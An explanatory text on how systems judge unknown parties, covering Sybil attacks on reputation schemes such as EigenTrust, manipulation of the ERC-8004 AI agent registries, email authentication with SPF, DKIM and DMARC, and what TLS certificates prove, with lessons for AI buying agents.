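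An authority also has to make sure that nobody registers twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and may be expensive. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers depend on the same check for duplicate registrations.

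### Why an attacker can copy a good reputation

A receiver that can't count the parties might still use ratings to decide which identities deserve attention. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric method of ranking identities by their ratings is Sybil-proof, meaning that no agent can improve its position by creating extra identities. A symmetric method calculates scores only from the pattern of who rated whom and how, so renaming the agents doesn't change their scores.

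The proof works by copying the network of ratings. Suppose a market has 100 agents, and a glove wholesaler has the highest score. An attacker registers 100 identities and has them rate one another in the same pattern as the original agents, so that one of them has the wholesaler's position in the copy. A symmetric method must give that identity and the wholesaler the same score because nothing in the pattern distinguishes them, so the attacker ties for first place without selling anything.

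A receiver can avoid this by starting from a point it already has reason to trust, which may be itself, and counting only trust that flows from there. Nobody in the original network has rated the copy, so no trust reaches it.

Cheng and Friedman showed that some methods of this kind are Sybil-proof. One treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity, and an agent's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the starting point. If honest agents' ratings of the attacker's identities have a total capacity of 5, the identities can pass those 5 units among themselves, but none can score more than 5.

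Some proposals for AI agents also use chosen starting points. In Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a draft standard for a trust registry, agents endorse one another, and the registry follows paths of endorsements starting from the agent that is deciding whom to trust. If that agent has refused to rely on another, its refusal overrides other agents' endorsements.

### How EigenTrust calculates a score

The best-known method with a trusted starting point is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off fake or corrupted files as real.

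First, each agent i looks at its own dealings with every other agent j and subtracts the bad ones from the good ones:

s(i, j) = good(i, j) − bad(i, j).

It then sets negative results to zero and divides by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1:

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i, k), 0).

Each agent's ratings are scaled to add up to 1, so an agent with a net 8 good dealings with one seller and 2 with another rates them 0.8 and 0.2. An agent therefore can't gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.

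Next, the method combines everyone's opinions, giving more weight to agents that others trust. The score t(j) of agent j is

t(j) = Σᵢ c(i, j) × t(i).

Each score depends on the others, so the method starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle.

This version is symmetric, and a group whose members rate only one another can exploit it. Suppose a wholesaler and an honest dealer have rated only each other, and an attacker's two agents, X and Y, have done the same. Each of the four agents starts with a quarter of the trust and keeps it, so the attacker holds half. If the attacker ran 98 such agents instead of two, it would hold 98%.

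EigenTrust therefore names some pre-trusted peers and gives them a fixed share, a, of all trust in every round:

t(j) = (1 − a) × Σᵢ c(i, j) × t(i) + a × p(j),

where p(j) is divided equally among the pre-trusted peers and is zero for everyone else. If a is 0.2 and the wholesaler is the only pre-trusted peer, the wholesaler ends up with 0.56 and the dealer with 0.44. X and Y fall to zero, and so would 98 agents in their place.

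The attacker can get some trust back by behaving well once. Suppose X makes an honest sale to the dealer, which then gives X a tenth of its trust. The attacker's agents now hold about 0.15 between them, whether there are two or two thousand.

X still gains from having an accomplice. If X rates nobody, EigenTrust sends X's trust back to the wholesaler, and X scores about 0.034. If X rates only Y, and Y rates only X, X scores about 0.084. A third or fourth identity would not raise X's score further. EigenTrust thus limits what an attacker can gain from Sybils but isn't strictly Sybil-proof.

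Its protection also depends on the pre-trusted peers being honest. Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing a network's designers and earliest users, who have little reason to damage it. An open market of AI agents has no obvious equivalent to these people, and a receiver that chooses its own pre-trusted peers must already know some reliable agents.

In EigenTrust, a newcomer has no ratings and so scores zero. As with SPORAS, this removes any gain from identity laundering but makes it hard to earn a first good rating, so EigenTrust has downloaders choose a random zero-score agent 10% of the time.

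Sybils can take up most of these trials. If 10 honest newcomers arrive alongside 990 fake ones, the honest ones get only 1% of the trials. The trials also work better for requests where little is at stake. A corrupted song does a downloader little harm, but a failed prepayment for gloves costs the buyer $50.

### An open registry of AI agents

The ERC-8004 blockchain registries let anyone register AI agents and rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

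Registering gives an agent a number and a link to a file that describes it and lists its services. Other users can then rate it from a wallet, a blockchain account that anyone can create, and pay a small fee for each transaction. The standard also describes independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had set them up on these blockchains during the study.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
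|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

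Most registrations therefore don't lead to an agent that anyone could use. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file. The figures of 3%, 4% and 15% may be slightly too low, because Xiong and colleagues counted a file as valid only if it contained the standard's exact identifier, which some working agents' files may lack. The figures may also be too high, since a file can list a service that doesn't work.

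OB-David reached a similar conclusion in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of Ethereum alone. Of the 34,019 agents counted by 9 June 2026, 95% had never received a rating. A reader replied that agents may have dealings off the blockchain, which the analysis would miss. That could explain the lack of ratings, but it is less likely to explain the missing files.

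### How many parties stand behind the agents?

Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets owned more than half of the agents on two of the blockchains, with 58.5% on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. On Ethereum, bulk transactions made up only 2.6% of registration transactions but created 48.3% of the agents.

Concentrated ownership doesn't prove a Sybil attack. A company may run many agents openly, and some platforms register agents for their customers. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different wallets.

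Ownership spread over many wallets proves just as little, because one party can create as many wallets as it likes. BNB Smart Chain looks the least concentrated, with the top 1% of wallets owning only 12.1% of agents. Yet 49,187 agents, almost all on that blockchain, share one description, which calls each an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". The registry can't show whether they belong to thousands of people who used the same template or to very few.

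Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a rare case where records listed both agents and their owners. Researchers at the security company Wiz found its database exposed and reported in February that it contained about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Someone who judged an opinion on Moltbook by how many agents shared it could have been counting the same few people many times.

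### How reliable are the Sybil flags?

The ERC-8004 registries don't list human owners, so Xiong and colleagues looked at where reviewers' money came from. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency before it can pay fees, and the blockchain records who sent it first. The researchers traced these first payments back from each reviewer and flagged reviewers with the same original source as possible members of one coordinated group. They also linked wallets with the same address across the three blockchains.

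A shared source of money is a reasonable clue that one party controls several wallets, but it can link unrelated wallets and miss related ones. Two strangers who bought currency from the same exchange might have received it from the same account. Xiong and colleagues ignored payments from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), which removes some links between unrelated wallets, but an exchange can also pay from an ordinary account. They report no false-positive rate. An attacker who funds each wallet from a different source would escape the test.

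The behavior of some groups greatly strengthens the case that their reviewers aren't independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours.

On Base, the researchers found 80 wallets that one operator had funded through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing after that. The main test would have missed this group because it skips wallets first funded by a contract.

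Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some operators may have been filling the registry with automated ratings for reasons other than promoting their own agents.

The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with signs of common control, not the share proven to be attackers. Even if many of the flags are wrong, a receiver can't safely treat ten ratings in these registries as ten independent opinions.

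### What does it cost to change a score?

The registry's one rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or authorized operator can't rate it. The owner can get around this by creating another wallet, sending it a little money and rating the agent from there.

The registry doesn't require a reviewer to have used the agent, either. Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, included no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment agents commonly use. A claimed proof of payment adds little if nobody checks it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a claimed proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without one.

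The study's most striking example concerns averages. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, which add up to about 155,045. The registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so an attacker can submit a rating of −155,045. The total falls to zero, and so does the average. In general, an attacker who wants to move an average from m to a target τ, when the agent already has n ratings, needs a single rating of

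(n + 1)τ − nm.

Accepting only ratings between 0 and 100 would protect this agent from a single rating, but most agents have very few ratings. If an agent has 4 ratings with a mean of 88, one more rating of 100 lifts its mean above 90. A single top rating could move the median agent past 90 in this way, and Xiong and colleagues put the cost at one transaction fee, between $0.0027 and $0.055.

Using the median instead of the mean offers limited protection when ratings are this cheap. An attacker would need 1,553 low ratings to drag down the median of the agent with 1,552 ratings, and they would cost $4.19 at Base's typical fee. Copying the whole market, as in Cheng and Friedman's proof, would cost about $330 for the 122,798 ratings on Base, plus the cost of registering the agents and setting up the wallets.

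There isn't much to steal yet. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, though that is 259 times the cost of a rating. They didn't establish whether anyone had lost money because of a manipulated score. If agents start to handle larger payments, the gain from manipulation will grow while the cost may stay below a cent.

### Who should filter the ratings?

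An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. It says the standard contributes by making ratings public in a common format, and expects others to build systems that judge reviewers and filter out the bad ones. Users can limit the standard's function for summarising ratings to reviewers they select, and the version now in use requires them to name some.

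This division of labor is reasonable in principle. A receiver that counts only reviewers it knows gets around Cheng and Friedman's result by choosing a trusted starting point. Different receivers can also choose different reviewers, so an attacker has no single list to infiltrate.

Xiong and colleagues reply that the systems meant to judge reviewers don't exist yet. They add that the registry's other filter, which selects ratings by their label, doesn't work well because labels have no fixed meaning. Ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Some reviewers on Base used the rating field to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

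Companies that display the data have started to filter it themselves. QuickNode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, calculates its scores only from ratings between 0 and 100 with certain labels. This excludes the rating of −155,045, but not a rating of 100 from a fake customer.

The early draft was stricter in some ways than the version Xiong and colleagues studied. It limited scores to between 0 and 100, and the agent had to sign a permission before a customer could rate it. The permission requirement would have prevented strangers from sabotaging a rival's score, but it would not have stopped owners from praising their own agents, since an agent could give permission to its owner's other wallets. A dishonest seller could also have withheld permission from customers likely to complain.

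### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose several changes to the standard but haven't tested them yet. The registry would hide agents with no working file, and each label would have a fixed scale. Scores would use a median or ignore extreme values, and no reviewer could contribute more than a set amount. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

These changes would make scores easier to interpret and stop the crudest attacks. But a limit per reviewer mostly encourages an attacker to create more reviewers, so the other proposals try to make fake reviewers harder to create.

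One proposal is to require every rating to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. This would raise the cost of sabotaging a competitor, because the attacker would have to buy something from it first. It would do less to prevent self-praise, since a seller that pays itself through a fake customer loses only the transaction fee. Another proposal addresses this by making it more expensive to influence ratings as the stakes rise, for example by requiring a deposit that a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the review.

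The most direct proposal would limit influence per principal instead of per wallet. The registry would group reviewers that share a source of money or a verified identity, and cap each group's contribution. It would also extend the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's group.

Grouping wallets by their source of money would probably catch much of the activity in the study, whose operators had little reason to hide it. But once the rule is public, an attacker can fund its wallets from separate sources. Honest customers of the same exchange might also have to share a single cap. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal for private credentials, notes that the standard's existing filter needs reviewers to be identifiable on the blockchain, so they lose some privacy. Verified identities would be harder to evade than funding records, but they require an authority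 that can tell one principal from another, as Douceur argued in 2002.

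## How does email treat a sender it has never seen?

Email servers at first accepted mail from everyone, which let strangers write to one another. But as Kitterman (2014) pointed out in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, a computer that sends mail can put any domain name in the sender's address, so spammers could write under other people's names. Receivers kept lists of known spammers and their servers. The lists didn't end the problem because spammers could easily fake an address and always find another server, as the hosting company Mythic Beasts recounts in *The Death of Email Forwarding*.

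In *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011) aimed to preserve the ability of "anyone to communicate with anyone else without introduction". Email providers therefore still accept mail from strangers, but they check which domain it comes from and give a new domain worse service than an established one.

### Three checks on one message

Suppose a small importer registers the domain brightgloves.example on Monday morning. That afternoon it emails an offer to a dental practice's Gmail account.

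The importer's server connects to Gmail and gives a return address for the message. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. The list is in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. Gmail looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. A pass means the domain's owner authorized that machine.

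SPF checks the return address, not the "From" address that the reader sees. A fraudster can therefore pass SPF by using his own domain in the return address and still put a well-known wholesaler's address in the From line.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature, which the sender's server calculates from the message's text and some of its headers. Gmail checks the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes in the DNS. A valid signature proves that the signing domain accepts some responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts. A fraudster can get a valid signature too, because any domain can sign any message. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) note in *From Matrix to Metrics* that a missing signature is hard to interpret, because the sender may be a forger or may not use DKIM.

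DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes the gap that the fraudster used. A message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The match can usually be loose, so mail.brightgloves.example would match brightgloves.example. The domain's owner also publishes a preference for how to handle mail that fails, which can be "none", "quarantine" (usually the spam folder) or "reject".

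| Check | What a pass proves | What happens when someone forwards the message |
|---|---|---|
| **SPF** | The owner of the return address's domain authorized the sending machine | Usually fails, because the forwarder's machine isn't on the list |
| **DKIM** | The signing domain accepts some responsibility, and the signed parts are unchanged | Usually still passes, unless the forwarder changes a signed part |
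| **DMARC** | The owner of the domain in the From line authorized its use | Passes if a matching DKIM signature survives |

The importer controls its new domain, so it can set up all three on Monday and pass. Gmail can then verify which domain sent the offer, but not whether the gloves exist. In its DMARC standard, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) stresses that a pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner, and that a receiver may still refuse the mail. DMARC also doesn't cover display names or lookalike domains, so an impostor can register a domain one letter away from the wholesaler's and pass every check.

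### What forwarding breaks

Suppose the dentist gave the importer an old university address that forwards mail to Gmail. Gmail now receives the message from the university's machine, which isn't on the importer's list, so SPF fails. If the university puts its own domain in the return address, SPF passes, but for a domain that doesn't match the From line. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, so the IETF requires domains with a "reject" policy to sign their mail with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone.

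An honest author's message can fail DMARC when it passes through a mailing list. The list typically replaces the return address with its own, and if it also adds a footer, it may invalidate the signature. If the author's domain has a "reject" policy and the subscriber's provider follows it, the provider refuses the message. The list's software may then treat the refusal as a sign that the subscriber's address no longer works and cancel the subscription.

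Under the IETF's revised version of DMARC, receivers must not refuse a message solely because it fails DMARC and the domain's policy is "reject". If they have no other evidence, they should treat the policy as "quarantine". The IETF released the revision in three documents on 20 May 2026. It moved the protocol onto the standards track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), and the IETF's record for *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* lists it as a Proposed Standard.

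The IETF doubts that this will change much, since few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail. Mailing list operators already work around the check, which is meant to keep the From line truthful, by replacing the author's address in that line, often with the list's own.

The revision also removed a setting that applied a domain's policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Länge and colleagues had advised against this setting because an attacker could get around it by sending more mail.

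### How providers treat newcomers

A provider that knows the sending domain can look up how that domain has behaved. Kitterman expected domain reputations to be more accurate than internet address reputations, because a domain usually stays with its owner for longer. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Gmail tracks volume and recipients' feedback, and sets limits, for each domain and each internet address. It can then deliver a message to the inbox, put it in the spam folder, or reject it temporarily or permanently.

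Many receivers give worse service for a while to senders with no history. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012) describes the oldest common method. When an unfamiliar server connects, the receiver replies with a temporary error and records the attempt. A normal mail server tries again later, and the receiver then accepts the message and remembers the server. Much of the software that spammers used never tried again, because moving on to the next address was more profitable than retrying the last one. The delay also gives blocklists time to add the server if it is sending spam elsewhere.

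Greylisting barely affects established senders, but it can delay or block legitimate mail from others. Some legitimate servers wait an hour or more before retrying, and a few never retry. If the sender's organisation retries from a different machine, the receiver treats it as a new sender and refuses the message again. If a server sends mail only occasionally, the receiver may delete its record between messages and keep treating it as new.

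Providers are also suspicious of new domains. Spamhaus, whose blocklists many of them use, says criminals register a domain, use it at once and drop it as soon as someone flags it. Honest owners seldom send bulk mail on the day they register. Spamhaus therefore automatically blocklists newly registered and long-dormant domains for 24 hours. It says most spam-protection companies flag a new domain for its first 30 days. Spam Resource (2023), a blog about email delivery, warned that Gmail, Yahoo and others probably refuse some or all mail from new domains for a time, to see what reputation the domains develop. The importer's offer may therefore not arrive on Monday, even though it passed all three checks.

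Once its mail is getting through, the importer has to increase its volume slowly. Google advises starting with a few messages to people who want them, and warns that suddenly doubling the volume can lead to limits or a worse reputation. A sender that exceeds its quota gets a temporary error and should wait at least ten minutes before trying again with a single connection. These delays and limits resemble the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model, but with email nobody has to cheat the newcomer.

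### The bulk-sender rules

For a long time, providers encouraged authentication but seldom required it. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that they would require it from anyone sending them 5,000 or more messages a day. Google's rules took effect in February 2024. Bulk senders must set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and the domain in the From line must match the domain that SPF or DKIM checks. Marketing messages must let people unsubscribe with one click. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM, along with an encrypted connection and correct DNS records for their servers.

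All senders must also keep the share of their messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, and Google recommends staying below 0.1%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, these thresholds are 15 and 5 complaints a day.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announces more temporary and permanent refusals from November 2025. It also announces a faster enforcement timetable for new domains, meaning those that have sent no more than 5,000 emails a day to personal Gmail addresses since the start of 2024. A domain that reaches the bulk threshold once is permanently a bulk sender, so it can't avoid the rules by sending less. Senders can still set their DMARC policy to "none", which is a request that receivers do nothing about forgeries.

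Microsoft introduced similar rules on 5 May 2025 for domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts. Like Google, it requires high-volume senders to pass both SPF and DKIM, according to its help page *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes the company as saying it decided to refuse failing mail outright so that nobody would have to wonder why a message was in the junk folder. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes a milder approach, in which Microsoft sends failing mail to the junk folder first and may refuse it if the problem continues.

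The rules greatly reduced unauthenticated mail. Neil Kumaran, who manages security products at Gmail, reported in October 2024 that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, according to tech360.tv. He put the reduction for 2024 at 265 billion messages. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, 2.5 million domains published new authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. The change is too large to dismiss just because Valimail sells authentication services and Google was judging its own policy.

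Many domains did only what the rules required. Länge and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement in which about half of the top million domains had a DMARC record, but fewer than 20% had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject".

### Spammers authenticate too

Fraud can persist even when unauthenticated mail falls. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counted 3.76 million phishing attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report 4th Quarter 2025*. It counted 425,808 in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report 2nd Quarter 2026*. These counts aren't limited to mail sent to the three providers, and phishing might have grown faster without the rules, but they suggest that authentication didn't stop phishing.

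Phishers can adapt easily because they can get a new identity for the price of a domain name, and a domain's owner can authenticate whatever he sends. Cloudflare reports that 89% of the unwanted messages it examined had passed authentication checks. In *How to Block Zero Day Domain Spam*, posted on a forum for mail administrators, Hendrickson complained of a flood of spam from domains registered early the same morning.

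TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026*, which uses data from Cloudflare's email filter, reports that 89.3% of messages passed DMARC in the third quarter of 2026, up from 87.5% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share that Cloudflare classed as malicious rose from 5.4% to 10.7%. Another 4.5% were spam. If no message counts as both, 15.2% of messages were malicious or spam. Since only 10.7% failed DMARC or came from a domain without a policy, at least 4.5% of all messages would have been unwanted but still passed.

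Authentication also used to be a poor signal because so many honest senders lacked it. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 89.6% of phishing emails didn't pass DMARC in January 2020, but neither did more than half of clean emails. The lack of a pass therefore multiplied the odds of phishing by less than 1.8. Authentication was the least important of the features the researchers used to tell phishing from clean mail.

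The bulk-sender rules have probably made failing authentication stronger evidence against a sender, because fewer honest senders now fail, and made passing weaker evidence in a sender's favor, because more spammers now pass. A receiver can therefore have good reason to require authentication but give little credit to a stranger who passes.

### Are small mail servers shut out?

People who run their own mail servers complain that the large providers have made independent email impractical. The authentication rules are a fairly weak basis for this complaint, because small senders are exempt from the strictest requirements, the standards are public, and DKIM needs no paid certificate. The providers can also point out that they now return error codes identifying the failed requirement, whereas senders get no notice when a message goes to a spam folder.

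The complaint is stronger when it concerns reputation, because a small server can't easily build the record that providers look for. If the importer sends 40 messages and one recipient reports spam, its spam rate is 2.5%, more than eight times Google's limit. If it shares an internet address with other senders, their conduct affects its reputation and they can use up the address's quota. Greylisting also most affects servers that rarely send mail.

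A small sender may have little recourse when a provider makes a mistake. Google offers help with delivery problems to bulk senders that meet all its requirements, but it doesn't accept requests from email providers to be added to a list of approved senders. Microsoft takes support tickets, and has acknowledged a fault that may have made it refuse more of the mail from certain internet addresses. In a 2025 comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, one sender wrote that Outlook.com had refused its business-critical mail for days even though the mail passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another user suggested mismatched domains as the cause, but those would have made the mail fail DMARC.

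These cases don't show how often providers refuse honest mail from small servers, and the providers don't publish that rate. The providers are right that they can't exempt small servers as a class, because spammers would then split their mail among many small servers. It would be better to let small senders appeal, which would take staff time but wouldn't weaken the filter.

### What carries over to AI agents

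DigiCert's *Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise* argues that DMARC is a useful model for authenticating AI agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. DigiCert sells digital certificates, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion, but parts of the model seem to carry over. A receiver can start a record for an unknown agent's domain without treating the domain as evidence of honesty. It can also demand more proof as the agent's activity grows, as email receivers do with the 5,000-message threshold.

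Agents often act through other services, so email's problem with forwarding is relevant to them too. A check on the last machine in the chain fails when an honest intermediary passes on a request. A signature that travels with the request can survive forwarding, and signed web requests for agents rely on the same idea.

Simple greylisting would achieve little against AI agents, since they can easily be programmed to try again. Waiting could still help because reports from other receivers may arrive in the meantime, which is the other reason Kucherawy and Crocker gave for it. But those reports depend on people noticing the abuse, and a buyer may need weeks to realise that its gloves aren't coming, whereas a Gmail user can recognise spam in a second and report it with one click.

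Volume limits also work better against spam than they would against a dishonest agent. A spammer earns little from each message and has to send a great many, so a limit of a few hundred a day can make spam unprofitable. A dishonest agent may need only one $5,000 order. A receiver that copied email's limits would therefore have to count the money or data at risk as well as the number of requests.

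Email systems can also be lenient with unknown senders because delivering a message commits the recipient to nothing. The dentist can read the importer's offer and ignore it. If an agent with permission to pay reads the offer, it may send the $50 within seconds of delivery, and marking the message as spam afterward will not recover the money.

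## What does a digital certificate prove about a stranger?

The importer's email links to its shop at brightgloves.example, and the dental practice's buying agent follows the link. Someone on the network between them could be impersonating the shop, so before the agent enters any card details, it needs to know that the machine answering it belongs to that domain. Websites use digital certificates to prove this. The organisations that issue certificates must meet very strict requirements, but the requirements for sites that hold them are very lenient.

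### Keys, certificates and root lists

The shop's owner generates a key pair, two long, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and uses it to make digital signatures. Anyone can use the other, the public key, to check those signatures, but nobody can use it to make new ones.

A visitor can't tell from a key pair alone who holds it. An impostor can generate one in a moment, claim that it belongs to brightgloves.example and sign everything correctly. The visitor needs somebody else to confirm that the key goes with the name. A certificate authority does this by signing a certificate, a short electronic document that contains the name and the public key.

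The visitor then needs the authority's public key to check that signature, and an impostor could fake that key too. Browser makers therefore build a list of authorities' keys, the root list, into the browser. Software that fetches pages without a browser, as many agents do, usually relies on a similar list. Each authority signs intermediate keys with its root key, then signs websites' certificates with the intermediate keys.

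The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the minimum rules for this public key infrastructure. Its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) allows a root certificate to last about 25 years. When an authority generates a root key, it must film the process or have an independent auditor witness it.

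### What a browser checks on a first visit

Some of the checking happens before anyone visits the shop. When the importer applies for a certificate, the authority typically gives it a random value to publish on its website or in its DNS records, then looks for the value there. An attacker who diverted the authority's internet traffic could make the authority look in the wrong place. The CA/Browser Forum therefore requires authorities to repeat the check from at least four other locations, rising to five on 15 December 2026. The locations must be at least 500 km apart, and at most one may fail to confirm the result.

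When a browser connects to the shop, the shop sends its certificate and any intermediate certificates. The browser checks that:

1. the certificate covers the domain in the address bar;
2. the certificate has not expired;
3. every signature is correct, and the chain of signatures ends at a key on the root list;
4. public logs have recorded the certificate, and the browser has no notice that the authority has cancelled it;
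5. the shop can use the matching private key to sign data from this particular connection, which an impostor with a copy of the certificate could not do.

If any check fails, the browser shows a warning or refuses to connect. If all the checks succeed, the page loads over an encrypted connection, but nobody has assessed whether the importer is trustworthy.

Browsers apply opposite defaults to unknown issuers and unknown sites. Anyone can set up an authority and issue a technically perfect certificate for brightgloves.example, but browsers reject it because the issuer isn't on their list. They accept the importer's shop on its first day because a listed authority issued its certificate.

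The break-even rule helps explain the difference. A dishonest authority could vouch for an impostor of any site on the web, so accepting an unknown authority risks an enormous loss, while displaying an unknown shop's page risks much less. The root list plays the same role as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, but it doesn't prevent Sybil attacks by site owners, since one party can get certificates for a thousand domains.

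### What the authority knows about the site's owner

Authorities offer three main levels of validation.

| Level | What the authority checks | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain validation** | The applicant controls the domain | The domain name only |
| **Organisation validation** | Also the organisation's name and address, and that it really requested the certificate | Which organisation holds the certificate |
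| **Extended validation (EV)** | Also the organisation's legal registration and place of business, under stricter rules | Which legal entity controls the site, with details that distinguish it from others of the same name |

With domain validation, the certificate authority makes no claim about who operates the site, according to MozillaWiki. The CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements* says that for organisation validation, the authority consults a reliable source, such as a government agency, and contacts the organisation to confirm the request.

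Even an extended validation certificate covers only the holder's identity, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026). It gives no assurance that the company is actively doing business, obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to buy from.

The CA/Browser Forum's rules used to require extra checks on "high risk" requests, such as those for names that phishers might want. Its members voted on a proposal to remove this requirement. The Forum posted the result on 28 October 2026 and released the change on 2 December. Certificate authorities may still screen such names voluntarily, but a receiver now has even less reason to treat a certificate as evidence of good intentions.

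### Phishing sites with valid certificates

Most phishing sites used to have no certificate. Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* reports that the security company PhishLabs found certificates on about 5% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2016 and on 49% two years later. By early 2019 the share had reached 58%, according to Anti-Phishing Working Group data cited in The SSL Store's *58% of Phishing Websites Now Use HTTPS*. Free certificates helped phishers, but also helped honest sites encrypt their connections.

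As with email authentication, wider adoption made a certificate less informative. If half of honest sites had a certificate in 2016, they would have been ten times as likely to have one as dishonest sites, so a certificate would have multiplied the odds that a site was honest by ten. At the 2019 rate for dishonest sites, it would have multiplied those odds by only 1.7, even if every honest site had one.

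Phishing sites still get valid certificates. eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) reported in August on a newly activated group of suspected sites. phishunt's *TLS Certificate Authorities*, a live tracker, has listed 567 active phishing sites, at least 413 of them with certificates from Google Trust Services or the Internet Security Research Group, which runs the free issuer Let's Encrypt. Those two also issue a huge number of certificates to honest sites, so the count doesn't show that they are unusually careless. A phisher who registers a lookalike domain does control it, so an authority can follow all the rules and still give him a certificate.

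### Why browsers stopped displaying company names prominently

Browsers used to show the company's name from an EV certificate beside the web address. Apple changed this in Safari in 2018. The Chrome Security UX team moved the name into a panel behind the lock icon in Chrome 77, and Hofmann (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, announced a similar change for Firefox 70.

The Chrome team's main reason was that the name didn't protect people. In its own research, including a large field experiment, and in earlier studies, users didn't appear to enter passwords or card numbers more carefully when the name was missing. The team accepted that no single study proved the display useless, but considered the overall evidence strong. It also found that some company names confused people.

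Much of this evidence is about human attention, so it doesn't show that EV certificates would be useless to software. A buying agent can read the company's details on every visit, but it could still confuse two companies with the same name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, unrelated to the well-known payments company Stripe, and obtained an EV certificate for it. An agent should therefore compare the registration number and place of registration as well as the name.

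### When an authority fails

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers accepted by default. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that the attack went undetected for more than a month and produced 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* reported that one of them let the attacker impersonate Google to any browser that trusted the certificate. About 300,000 Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran, appeared to have been exposed.

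Google's own choice of authority did not protect its users, because browsers would accept a certificate for Google's domain from any authority on the list. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. That ended DigiNotar's certificate business and disrupted the Dutch government's online services, which had relied on its certificates.

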